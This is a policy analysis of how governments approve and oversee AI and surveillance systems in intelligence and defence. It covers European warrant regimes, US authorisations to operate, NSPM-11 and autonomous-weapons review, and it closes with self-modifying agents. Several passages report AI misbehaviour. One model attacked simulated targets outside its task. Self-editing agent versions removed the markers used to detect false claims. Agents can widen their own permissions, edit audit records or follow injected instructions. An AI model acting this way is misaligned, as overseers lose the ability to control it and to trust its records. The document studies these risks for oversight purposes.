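Until 2016, British ministers alone gave final approval for interception warrants. *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, a 2015 report by a panel of outside experts called the ISR Panel, describes how each request passed through the agency and the minister's department, including their lawyers, before it reached the minister. The minister could still refuse a lawful and proportionate request because of the political risk. Nobody published how often this happened.

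The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 added a second approval, known as the double lock. A minister decides to issue the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, using the principles courts apply when reviewing government decisions. If a commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body, to decide. Urgent targeted warrants can take effect before the commissioner's review, which must follow within three working days.

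The minister and the judge both examine the intrusion, but the minister can also consider embarrassment and diplomatic damage, which a judge should not. The judge has nothing to gain from the operation. A bulk interception warrant must state the operational purposes for which staff may select material for examination, but it need not name the model that does the selecting. A commissioner could ask about the model when assessing proportionality, and a careful one would, but the Act does not require separate approval of the model.

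Dutch law is closer to the French approach. Under the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, before a service uses the most intrusive powers, a three-member commission, the TIB, checks whether the minister's permission is lawful. If the TIB finds it unlawful, the permission lapses and the minister cannot override the decision. This makes the TIB stronger at this stage than the CNCTR, which has to rely on a court when the Prime Minister disagrees.

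The TIB must approve one kind of analysis as well as collection. A Dutch service needs permission, and therefore the TIB's approval, to identify people or organisations by automated analysis of metadata (information about a communication, such as its time and the numbers involved) from bulk interception. The permission covers the use of this analysis in an investigation but does not limit the service to a particular version of the software, and the Act has no equivalent of the French list of design parameters. A temporary act of 2024 moved some checks on investigations into hostile cyber programmes from the TIB to the regulator that supervises operations as they run and can stop them.

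Germany created its approving body in response to a May 2020 ruling against the government by the Federal Constitutional Court. The court held that the constitution protects foreigners abroad against surveillance by the BND, the foreign intelligence service, and that the existing controls were inadequate. Until then the Federal Chancellery had been the BND's main supervisor. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a study by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), accepts that a supervising ministry does much to make the services accountable, but does not count this control as oversight in the strict sense because it is not independent.

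Germany's parliament created the Independent Control Council in 2021, and it began work in 2022. Its judicial arm, made up of former judges of the highest federal courts, reviews orders for strategic foreign surveillance by the BND, the foreign intelligence service, before they are carried out. Its decisions are binding on the BND. A second, administrative arm also checks how the BND handles data. As in Britain, prior approval covers a surveillance measure with a purpose and a duration, and the software is examined mainly in later checks.

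### What the Strasbourg court requires

These four European countries are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. On 25 May 2021 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided two cases on bulk interception, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. The Court accepted that states may intercept in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards". The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage. A body independent of the executive must authorise the operation when its object and scope are defined, and independent review must be available afterwards.

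The Court described bulk interception as a process in which the intrusion grows. An agency first collects and briefly stores communications. It then applies selectors, which are search terms such as an email address or phone number, and analysts examine the matching material. Finally, the agency keeps and uses the results and may share them with others.

The old British regime violated the right to privacy on three counts. Ministers authorised interception without approval from an independent body, warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to identifiable individuals did not need prior internal approval. Sweden already required prior approval by a court, but it lost its case because it had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, no duty to consider privacy before sharing material with foreign partners,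 and no effective review after the event.

The requirement about selectors is the closest the judgments come to requiring approval of an analytical system. The authorising body must know what kinds of selectors the agency will use, but the Court did not ask it to check each one, which would be impossible with many thousands of them. A trained model may have no selectors in this sense, because it gives each communication a score and there is no list for a judge to read by category. The judgments arguably imply that the authorising body must then learn what kinds of features determine the score, since it would otherwise know less about an AI system than about a list of phone numbers. This would extend the two rulings, which concerned older methods, and a government could reply that the Court left states free to choose how to select communications.

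### Yearly approvals in the United States

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves some surveillance target by target. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, however, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify, for up to a year at a time, categories of foreign intelligence that the agencies may collect from American communications companies about foreigners abroad. The court reviews the certification and the agencies' procedures for choosing targets, limiting the keeping and sharing of Americans' data, and searching what they have collected, but it does not approve individual targets. Congress has only ever enacted section 702 for limited periods, so the arrangement depends on repeated renewal.

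Procedures are more general than a warrant, and in one respect approving them is closer to approving a system. A rule that staff must record their reasons before searching for an American's name applies whether a person or a program runs the search. The court also reviews how the agencies have followed the procedures, as it did in its 2018 opinion on improper FBI searches. Judges could review what an AI tool had done over the year in the same way.

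An agency can change its software between yearly reviews without changing the procedures. The court would learn of the new tool if the government described it or if someone reported a breach it caused. Much of American foreign intelligence work is carried out under Executive Order 12333, and no court approves that collection or analysis.

### Whether a judge can assess a model

Sceptics argue that a judge can decide whether watching a suspected arms dealer is proportionate, because that question is about people and reasons, but that a model with billions of numerical weights contains no reasons a judge could test. On this view, the judge will read a summary by the agency that wants the model, and the approval will give a court's authority to something the court has not understood.

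A judge can assess much of what makes a model acceptable with ordinary arithmetic and no training in computer science. Suppose a service wants to scan 10 million connections, of which 100 involve a real threat. The model finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one harmless connection in a thousand. It will then raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. Such a flag cannot justify opening somebody's messages, though it might justify a further check of the records. To work this out, the judge has to ask for the error rates, the number of connections and the consequence of a flag.

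Checking whether the error rates are accurate is harder, and a judge needs technical help to do it. An agency measures them on test data, which may differ from real traffic. A model may also have learned to treat a language or a neighbourhood as a sign of danger, which an overall error rate will not reveal. British law provides for a Technology Advisory Panel to advise the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and the American court can appoint outside experts, including experts in communications technology. In the Netherlands, only two of the TIB's three members have to be experienced judges, and technologists have held the third seat.

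Advice of this kind improves the questions judges ask, but an adviser who sees only the application can do little to improve the answers, because they know little more than the judge does. Vieth-Ditlmann (2019), in *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight*, found that the filters agencies use to protect certain groups rarely undergo independent checks for accuracy. The brief proposes seven tools for overseers, many of which need direct access to the agencies' operational systems. One would track each authorisation through to the later use of the data, so that an overseer could see whether a search still served the approved purpose. The permanent access that France gives the CNCTR fits this proposal well, but its value depends on the skill of the engineers who use it.

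Conditions on the approval also help by turning a technical question into a factual one. An approver who cannot predict how a model will behave can still limit the approval to a named version, cap the share of false alarms, require the agency to return for approval if it retrains the model, and let the permission expire after two months. The approver later has to decide only whether the agency met these terms, which is familiar work for a judge. French law already sets a short first period and requires figures for renewal, but it does not cap errors and requires only a notice for a new version.

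The NSA alert list shows why conditions and technical advice at the time of approval are not enough. The American court set a clear condition, and the agency breached it for years while reporting that it complied. Better technical advice would not have helped unless the adviser had looked at the running system. Conditions therefore do little unless someone inspects the system after approval.

The reply is also stronger for models that sort data than for agents. A sorting model repeats one task, so its error rate describes it fairly well. An agent chooses its own steps, so a judge could learn little from a list of design parameters about which database it might try to enter next. The useful conditions for an agent are limits on the accounts, data and actions available to it. A judge can write those limits into an order, but the officials who run the network have to implement them.

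## Approval inside the executive: network security, AI policy and weapons review

In the United States, officials in the executive branch decide whether to approve AI systems without involving a judge. A system that requires no warrant or court order still needs permission to run on a classified network and must follow the president's AI policy. If it can choose and attack targets, it may also need a weapons review.

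### The authorisation to operate

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes the heads of US agencies responsible for protecting their computer systems. Agencies have long carried out much of this duty through the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step procedure written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agency applies the same steps to a translation model as to a payroll database.

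The agency first names the people responsible and decides which equipment, software and connections count as part of the system. Staff then categorise the system by rating the harm that would follow if someone stole its information, altered it or made it unavailable. They rate each kind of harm low, moderate or high. A tool that holds intercepted calls might rate high for theft but only moderate for unavailability, if analysts could manage without it for a day. The ratings determine a standard set of security controls, such as encryption, login rules and activity logs. Staff select from these, adjust them to the system and put them in place. For national security systems, the interagency Committee on National Security Systems decides which controls belong in the standard set.

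An assessor then checks the controls by reading documents, interviewing staff and running tests. The system's owner lists the weaknesses that remain and a date for fixing each one. The authorising official receives this list, the security plan and the assessor's report, and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. If the official signs, the system can run, and the final step, monitoring, continues for as long as the system is running.

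Only a government employee can be an authorising official. Deputies can do the preparatory work, but officials must make the decision themselves. They can attach conditions, such as keeping the system off a particular network, and can later withdraw the approval. Defense Department approvals have traditionally lasted up to three years, although an official can also let one continue under constant monitoring. In September 2025 the department announced a successor to the framework, with five phases from design to operations and more automated monitoring.

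Naming the official who approves a system gives investigators someone to question when it causes harm, and many approval procedures don't do this. But the official usually belongs to the organisation that wants the system, and nobody outside that organisation has to agree.

The assessor's tests show whether an intruder could get into the system, whether users could open files they have no clearance for, and whether the logs would reveal either. The tests don't have to measure how often a model mistranslates a threat or ranks a harmless person as suspicious. A model can satisfy every security control and still make these errors often, so a careful agency measures them separately.

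AI has security weaknesses that a payroll database lacks. For example, an agent may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document it reads. The Pentagon has a guide that adapts its cybersecurity requirements to AI, and since 8 September 2026 it has applied the guide to AI tools that help write the department's proprietary software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under the new instruction, developers may use only AI services that meet the guide's requirements and have explicit cybersecurity approval. Suppliers must let designated authorities audit and monitor the use of these services. Developers must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. These rules concern AI that writes and tests software,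 but a similar record for models that sort intelligence would let an auditor identify which version produced a doubtful result.

### Why a secure system can still be unlawful

The authorisation to operate is based on security risk because the law behind it is meant to protect information from theft, damage and interruption. The specialists who do the assessment are trained to find those problems. An agency's lawyers and, for some programmes, a court decide whether the agency may lawfully run a particular search.

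The NSA alert list would probably have passed a security assessment. Cleared staff ran it on the agency's own network, and the software made the comparisons its engineers had designed it to make. An assessor who found every control in place would have had no reason to ask whether the court had allowed those comparisons.

NIST's catalogue of controls also covers privacy, and one control requires an agency to determine and document its legal authority for processing personal data. This would expose a system with no legal basis, but the NSA could have cited the court's order, which did allow it to use the telephone records. The NSA breached a condition of that order, and somebody would have had to compare the condition with the running software to find the breach. An engineer and a lawyer working together are best placed to do this, but the security procedure does not require them to meet.

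### Pressure to approve faster

Officials have long complained that security approvals take too long, and delays can cost lives when troops are under attack. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on 28 September 2026 giving the department 30 days to set up a single process for approving the operation and connection of counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The aim is to approve tested systems within days or weeks. If another service or federal agency has already cleared a component, approvers must use its documentation. When tests point to a low or manageable risk, approvers are to grant interim or time-limited approvals while staff finish the longer-term paperwork.

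The memo also makes it harder to refuse a commander's request. Anyone who rejects one must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If an approver has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 10 November that Hegseth had since issued a corrected copy of the memo, so some of these details may have changed.

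These rules are reasonable for a device that does one job, since an earlier test of the same device in the same role is good evidence. They would be more dangerous for an AI agent on an intelligence network. Two agencies can give the same agent different tools and data, so a clearance from one is weaker evidence of how it will behave at the other. An official who doubts an agent should also be able to refuse it without having to defend the refusal to the secretary's staff. The memo does not cover such agents, but it shows the direction in which the department wants approvals to move.

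### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

In October 2024, President Biden set rules for the government's use of AI in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and an accompanying framework. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the framework prohibited certain uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing the risks. The prohibited uses included tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and taking humans out of actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

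An official could check a proposed system against these lists before it ran, and an engineer could cite a written rule when refusing an improper request. But the lists were executive policy, so any later president could cancel them without asking Congress. President Trump did so on 5 June 2026 by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

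NSPM-11 is organised into four "pillars", whereas the earlier framework used lists. Under the adoption pillar, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Adaptation, another pillar, means using commercial and open-source models from a range of suppliers, and customising them or building new ones where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

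The assurance pillar requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, to comply with law and policy, and to be rigorously tested. It also requires agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's approval. The accountability pillar bars the use of AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance.

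Controllability is the requirement most relevant to a system that exceeds its mandate. The White House memorandum defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An agency that cannot reconstruct what an AI agent did has not met the first half of this definition. The memorandum defines steerability separately as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Steerability alone would not keep an agent within its mandate, because the agent could break into a database while pursuing the objective it was given.

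The definition of controllability does not specify whether corrective action means shutting the system down or merely adjusting it. The memorandum also does not specify how quickly either must be possible or who decides that correction is needed. NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting, analysing and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but none of its published orders uses the term. The definition may be meant for the policies that other officials have to write.

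Commanders, directors and heads of agencies "at every level of command" are responsible for the obligations on speech, bias, surveillance and privacy, so they cannot blame the software. This is less helpful for deciding what a particular commander should have known, since the head of a large agency cannot follow thousands of agent runs. An authorisation to operate is more specific, because one official signs it for one system.

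NSPM-11 left much of the practical content for later. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the director of the White House budget office (OMB) 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy with reporting requirements for governing AI in national security systems. A classified annex was due by the same date. By 3 October, officials had to submit standard methods for testing AI and develop a joint strategy for managing its risks. Agency heads must then update their own policies and review them every year.

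The classified annex could contain strict prohibitions or broad permissions, and the public cannot find out which. Cleared members of Congress could ask to see it, but the memorandum does not require anyone to send it to them.

### The civilian rules that NSPM-11 points to

Under NSPM-11, the new governance policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian systems, such as memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025. That memorandum treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A program that recommends whether someone should receive disability benefits could qualify, but one that sorts an office's mail normally would not.

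Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an assessment of its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, and ensure that a human can intervene. It must also give people affected by a decision a way to appeal or seek a remedy where appropriate, and it should consult users and the public.

If a high-impact system does not meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop using it until it does. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after a written risk assessment. The officer must find that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB.

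The duty to stop would be the most valuable part of M-25-21 to carry over to security services. It makes stopping the default, so a reviewer needs to show only that the agency skipped a required practice, not that an untested system has already hurt someone.

Testing, monitoring and training could carry over with few changes, but appeals could not because of secrecy. Security agencies would also find the waiver easier to obtain. A benefits office would struggle to show that pausing a program creates an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but a signals intelligence agency could say this about much of its work. A good version for national security would therefore need someone outside the agency to see every waiver. NSPM-11 does not require this, and the words "to the extent appropriate" allow the drafters to omit the duty to stop.

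### The dispute over NSPM-11

The administration's case rests mainly on speed and choice. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes NSM-25 as outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and a dangerous dependence on single suppliers. It adds that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks. The fact sheet does not explain how rules about prohibited and high-impact uses would have made agencies depend on one supplier.

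A stronger argument for the memorandum is that models change too quickly for a fixed list. Officials wrote the old framework in 2024, when few agencies had to decide how much freedom to give an agent on their own networks. Annual reviews could correct the rules sooner. Delay could also reduce accuracy, because analysts who cannot get a current model may keep using a worse one. The memorandum also has supporters outside the government. *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, which Rocco wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents the updated policies and the recruitment of technical staff as progress.

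EPIC objects that NSPM-11 contains a promise to respect constitutional rights and privacy but little information on how agencies should do so. The published text supports this criticism, because it cancels the old framework immediately and leaves the replacement for later. From 5 June, agencies therefore had general principles instead of a public list of prohibited uses. Surveillance law and the Constitution still applied, but neither contains specific rules for testing or monitoring a model.

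EPIC also criticises the memorandum for referring to the privacy of "American citizens", since many of the same protections cover noncitizens in the United States. A presidential memorandum cannot remove those protections, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to carry it out consistently with the law. But officials writing new procedures could still take the phrase literally and, for example, build a privacy filter that recognises only citizens.

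A report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows how little written principles can achieve on their own. In 2021 the Pentagon sent its staff a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, one from each. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage.

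Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department, but the answers on monitoring are still worrying because controllability under NSPM-11 depends on monitoring. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps to teach staff about the tenets. By February 2026 it had filled only three and was unlikely to fill the rest. This shortage began before NSPM-11 and would have hampered a detailed framework too.

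### The senior review of autonomous weapons

The Defense Department has had a separate approval process for autonomous weapons since 2012, under Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this standard has lacked a clear definition.

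An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials at each of two stages, unless an exemption applies. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A working group of lawyers, testers, technologists and military staff advises them.

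At the first stage, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing. They must be satisfied that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for instructions. Lawyers give a preliminary opinion on whether the weapon's intended use complies with the law of war. At the second stage, the officials look at test results, training, and whether operators can understand the controls, and the lawyers complete their review. A change in how the weapon operates can require new testing.

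Unlike an authorisation to operate, this review covers how a system will behave and whether its use will be lawful. Three officials with different responsibilities are also less likely to overlook a problem than one. But all three work for the same secretary, and no outsider takes part.

### Exemptions, waivers and systems outside the directive

The exemptions mostly cover defence against objects that arrive too quickly for a person to respond. For example, a weapon does not need the senior review if an operator supervises it while it defends a base or crewed ship against incoming missiles. The 2023 version extended this to the defence of deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Both exemptions apply only when the weapon attacks equipment, not people. Weapons that have no autonomous mode and engage only targets chosen by an operator are also exempt, as are systems that use non-lethal,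 non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review. Congress has demanded notice of these waivers, which would let the defence committees ask questions and perhaps restrict funding, but the waivers do not need their consent. The legal review can also face time pressure. ExecutiveGov reports that lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need.

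The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. The second exclusion affects more of the AI that services use today. Suppose a program ranks 200 buildings as possible targets and an officer approves the first 20 in an hour. The aircraft that bombs them engages only targets a human chose, so neither the aircraft nor the ranking program needs the senior review, even though the officer's approval may depend almost entirely on the ranking. Commanders and their lawyers still have to check each strike, but they might not know the program's overall error rate.

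An agent that attacks computer networks also falls outside the directive, however autonomous it is. GPT-6 Astra showed this kind of behaviour in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, where it attacked simulated targets outside its task. A US service that wanted such an agent would need an authorisation to operate and whatever permission its cyber operation required, but not the three signatures that a new autonomous missile might need.

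The number of weapons that do need the review is likely to grow, while reviewers' superiors are asking for speed. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, accepts that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to an article carried by NDTV. The doctrine states that AI requires unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. On 30 September Hegseth ordered the department to plan an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, and a day later the army's guidance called for faster fielding of autonomous weapons by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2 December 2026) reports that Project Agincourt's leaders have since set near-term deadlines for the command.

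### The missed or unpublished deadlines

NSPM-11 ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September 2026, which was also the deadline for the governance policy for national security systems. A limited search of news coverage up to early December found no report that the government had issued either document. The government may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the documents without publishing them, as the Pentagon did with its targeting doctrine. Congress should eventually learn of a new directive even if it is not published, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09.

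The revision will have to deal with disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The definition determines which projects need senior approval, so a narrower one could exempt a whole class of weapons without anyone having to grant a waiver.

### What Congress has proposed

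The Senate Armed Services Committee finished work in June 2026 on a defence authorisation bill that would put much of this system into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require the existing weapons review by statute and add criteria for testing. It would also specify more fully what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or stop its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

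Those records would be useful after a bad strike, although a neural network may not have "logic" that a person could read. The department might have to keep the input data, model version and scores so that testers could run the decision again. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful to record because they reveal faults before anyone dies.

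The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions and against opponents who adapt. The administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, which would leave it hardly able to run harder tests on more weapons. The provision's value therefore depends partly on a separate spending bill.

The Senate text would also prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Biden's framework had a related prohibition until NSPM-11 rescinded it. A statute would be more durable because a president could not cancel it alone. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons.

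None of these provisions had become law by late November. The Senate failed on 14 July to get the votes to begin debate on its defence bill and had not returned to it by mid-November. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) described the talks as still under way on 28 November. If Congress does not pass a final version before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the Senate committee would have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and Senator Jack Reed, who introduced the bill on which the committee based most of its AI provisions, is in line to chair it.

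## Systems that change after approval

Ministers, judges and officials approve a system as it is when they consider it. Most software then stays the same until somebody installs a new version. But some AI systems keep notes on past jobs, write programs for later use or train on their own output, so the system running in June may differ from the one an official approved in January. Self-modification is any change that a system causes in its own weights, memory, tools, instructions or permissions. Because the mandate specifies the approved version, a system that modifies itself can end up outside its mandate without anyone having decided to change the system.

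### What can change

Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Developers normally set them by training and then freeze them. A system can change its own weights by gathering examples of its past work, keeping the ones that scored well and starting a training run on them. Nobody can read billions of weights and work out what the new version will do differently, so staff have to test it again.

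Memory is text or data that an agent stores and consults later. An agent might note that analysts liked a short summary, retrieve the note the next day and write another short one. This changes the agent's behaviour without changing its weights. People can read the notes, but few will read them all if there are tens of thousands.

Tools are programs that an agent can run, and some agents write their own. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of Voyager, a research agent that wrote small JavaScript programs to play the video game Minecraft. Instructions are the standing text that describes an agent's job and limits. An agent can rewrite its instructions if it has permission to edit the file that holds them.

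Permissions are the accounts and databases that the network lets a system use, and the actions it lets the system take. An agent can widen its permissions without any change to the model, by using a password it finds in a file or by asking an automated help desk that grants the request.

Tan points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still decide whether to attack. Lifting that rule could turn the Altius into an autonomous weapon with little change to its software.

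A supplier's update can alter the same parts of a system as self-modification, but people at the supplier decided to make the update and can usually explain it. When a system modifies itself, there may be nobody who can explain the change. The data can also change while the system stays the same. For example, a transcription tool tested on one dialect may start to receive calls in another. The tool is still the approved version, but its test results no longer show how well it works.

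The boundary between ordinary software development and self-modification is less clear when an agent proposes a change to itself and an engineer accepts it. This is ordinary development if the engineer has read and understood the change. An engineer who accepts 200 changes in an afternoon probably hasn't, so the agent is in practice modifying itself.

### How agents drift

In May 2025, researchers from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program but leaves the underlying model unchanged. The researchers' software tests each new version on programming tasks, and working versions go into an archive, where they can be used as starting points for later ones. Over 80 rounds of editing and testing, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%.

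The researchers also tried to use the method to stop the agent from falsely claiming that it had run tools. Some versions scored well by removing the markers that the checking software used to detect false claims. A system that can edit its own program may also be able to edit the records that auditors rely on.

Safety can also decline when nobody is trying to improve a safety score. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined unintended harmful drift through changes in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps it follows). Learning from self-generated data weakened models' safety training even when the data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. An official therefore can't clear a retrained model just by checking the training data for harmful material. The paper suggests that drift through memory happens because agents rely too much on past experience without questioning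 it.

The paper recommends a short round of safety training after a model has trained itself, and automated safety checks for tools that agents create or reuse, though it did not test the tool checks. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes the loss of safety training as a form of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites something the model learned earlier. An agent may then follow harmful instructions that it used to refuse.

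An agency could measure some of this drift by comparing the agent's behaviour before and after it changes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares models with and without memories of earlier tasks that had received good feedback, using the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of queries. If an agent gave 10 unsafe responses to 200 queries before it acquired its memories and 30 to the same number of queries afterwards, the rate would have risen from 5% to 15%. The report tests tools separately, by having agents create and reuse them in sensitive tasks and by exposing agents to malicious code repositories.

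*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* describes a "capability ratchet", in which an agent's tool library gains abilities and never loses any. The agent may adopt a tool with a hidden malicious function, or drop a safety tool because it slows the work. It may also combine harmless tools in a harmful way. For example, a program that finds names in a document and another that looks up addresses may each pass a review, but together they can produce a list of people's homes.

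These studies used research agents and mostly counted unsafe responses or failures in tests. An agent can exceed its mandate without failing such tests, for example by reading a database it isn't authorised to read. The results therefore can't predict how often a system on a classified network would drift, but they are a good reason not to assume that pre-approval test results still hold a year later.

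### Changes to American weapons

The most detailed public US rules on changes to approved systems cover weapons and are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the published text of Directive 3000.09. Any change after a weapon's initial operational testing must undergo appropriate checks to ensure that critical safety features have not deteriorated. The tests must also identify new "operating states", defined as variables reflecting the status of the system. The Pentagon's testing office can order extra tests of each new state. If the way the weapon moves between states has changed, the whole system may need operational testing again.

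The directive does not name machine learning, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) gives it as an example of what could change a system's operating state and so require new tests. This is a sensible reading, since the directive covers "any further changes" whatever their cause. But the procedure works best when changes come one at a time. If a weapon learned continuously in the field, testers would always be examining an outdated version. The simplest way to comply is to freeze the model during operations, retrain it at a base and test the result before sending it back.

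The directive was written with frequent changes in mind. Testers must confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data, partly so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour. Slow retesting would defeat this purpose, because a weapon with a known fault would stay in use while its repair waited for approval.

Larger changes require another senior review before development and again before fielding. This applies if the modified weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the senior officials approved, so that the weapon falls outside the scope of the approval. The directive gives no number or test for "substantially". A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if asked. The military department that owns the weapon will often be the first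 to judge whether a review is needed, although it has the most to lose from a delay.

Retraining is a difficult case under this wording. The better reading is that a retrained model can differ substantially even if nobody has edited its code, because the new numbers in its calculations may determine whether the weapon identifies a lorry as a missile launcher. Engineers could still argue that the algorithm is the same because the program runs the same calculations.

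Lawyers must also review any planned modification for consistency with domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. Commanders in the field must ensure that, without the senior officials' approval, nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. That would cover a decision to let a drone like the Altius attack without an operator's consent. A self-modification is harder to fit into these rules, because legal review applies to an "intended" modification, and somebody has to notice an unintended one before they can submit it for review.

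The directive requires senior officials to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that monitoring is in place for changes in its operating environment, data and use. The directive does not cover intelligence systems, but a similar duty would suit them.

### Changes to other systems

An American authorisation to operate covers specified equipment, software and connections. A new connection or unknown program changes the risk that the authorising official accepted, and security staff have ways of detecting both. They are less likely to notice that the notes an AI agent keeps have made its summaries less accurate, because this can happen without affecting the network's security.

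The rule against unapproved changes in NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, covers only changes made by a "commercial entity or adversary", so it does not cover those made by an AI agent on a government network. The memorandum's public text does not mention systems that modify themselves, although its general requirement for controllable systems would apply to them. The policies that the memorandum required officials to write could fill this gap.

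On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared unconstitutional laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let the police automatically analyse large stores of personal data. The court warned that complex systems can move away from their original human programming as they learn, which makes their results harder to trace and could weaken the state's control over them. It held that the police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards that keep protection adequate even though people can't fully trace how the system reached its result.

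The judgment concerned police forces, not Germany's foreign intelligence service, and it does not govern military AI. Its reasoning could still apply to intelligence work, since the same court held in 2020 that the constitution limits the service's surveillance abroad. A tool that ranks intercepted messages would raise the same traceability problem. The safeguards might have to differ, however, because police work more often leads to a trial where a defendant can challenge the evidence.

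Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and changes that fit the description do not count as substantial. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security or defence, but a security service could adopt the same method.

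### A worked example

American agencies have little settled guidance for an agent that changes itself. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees how they protect classified information, acknowledged more generally in a March 2026 notice that agencies are often adopting AI faster than the government can develop guidance, governance structures and risk management policies (ISOO, 2026).

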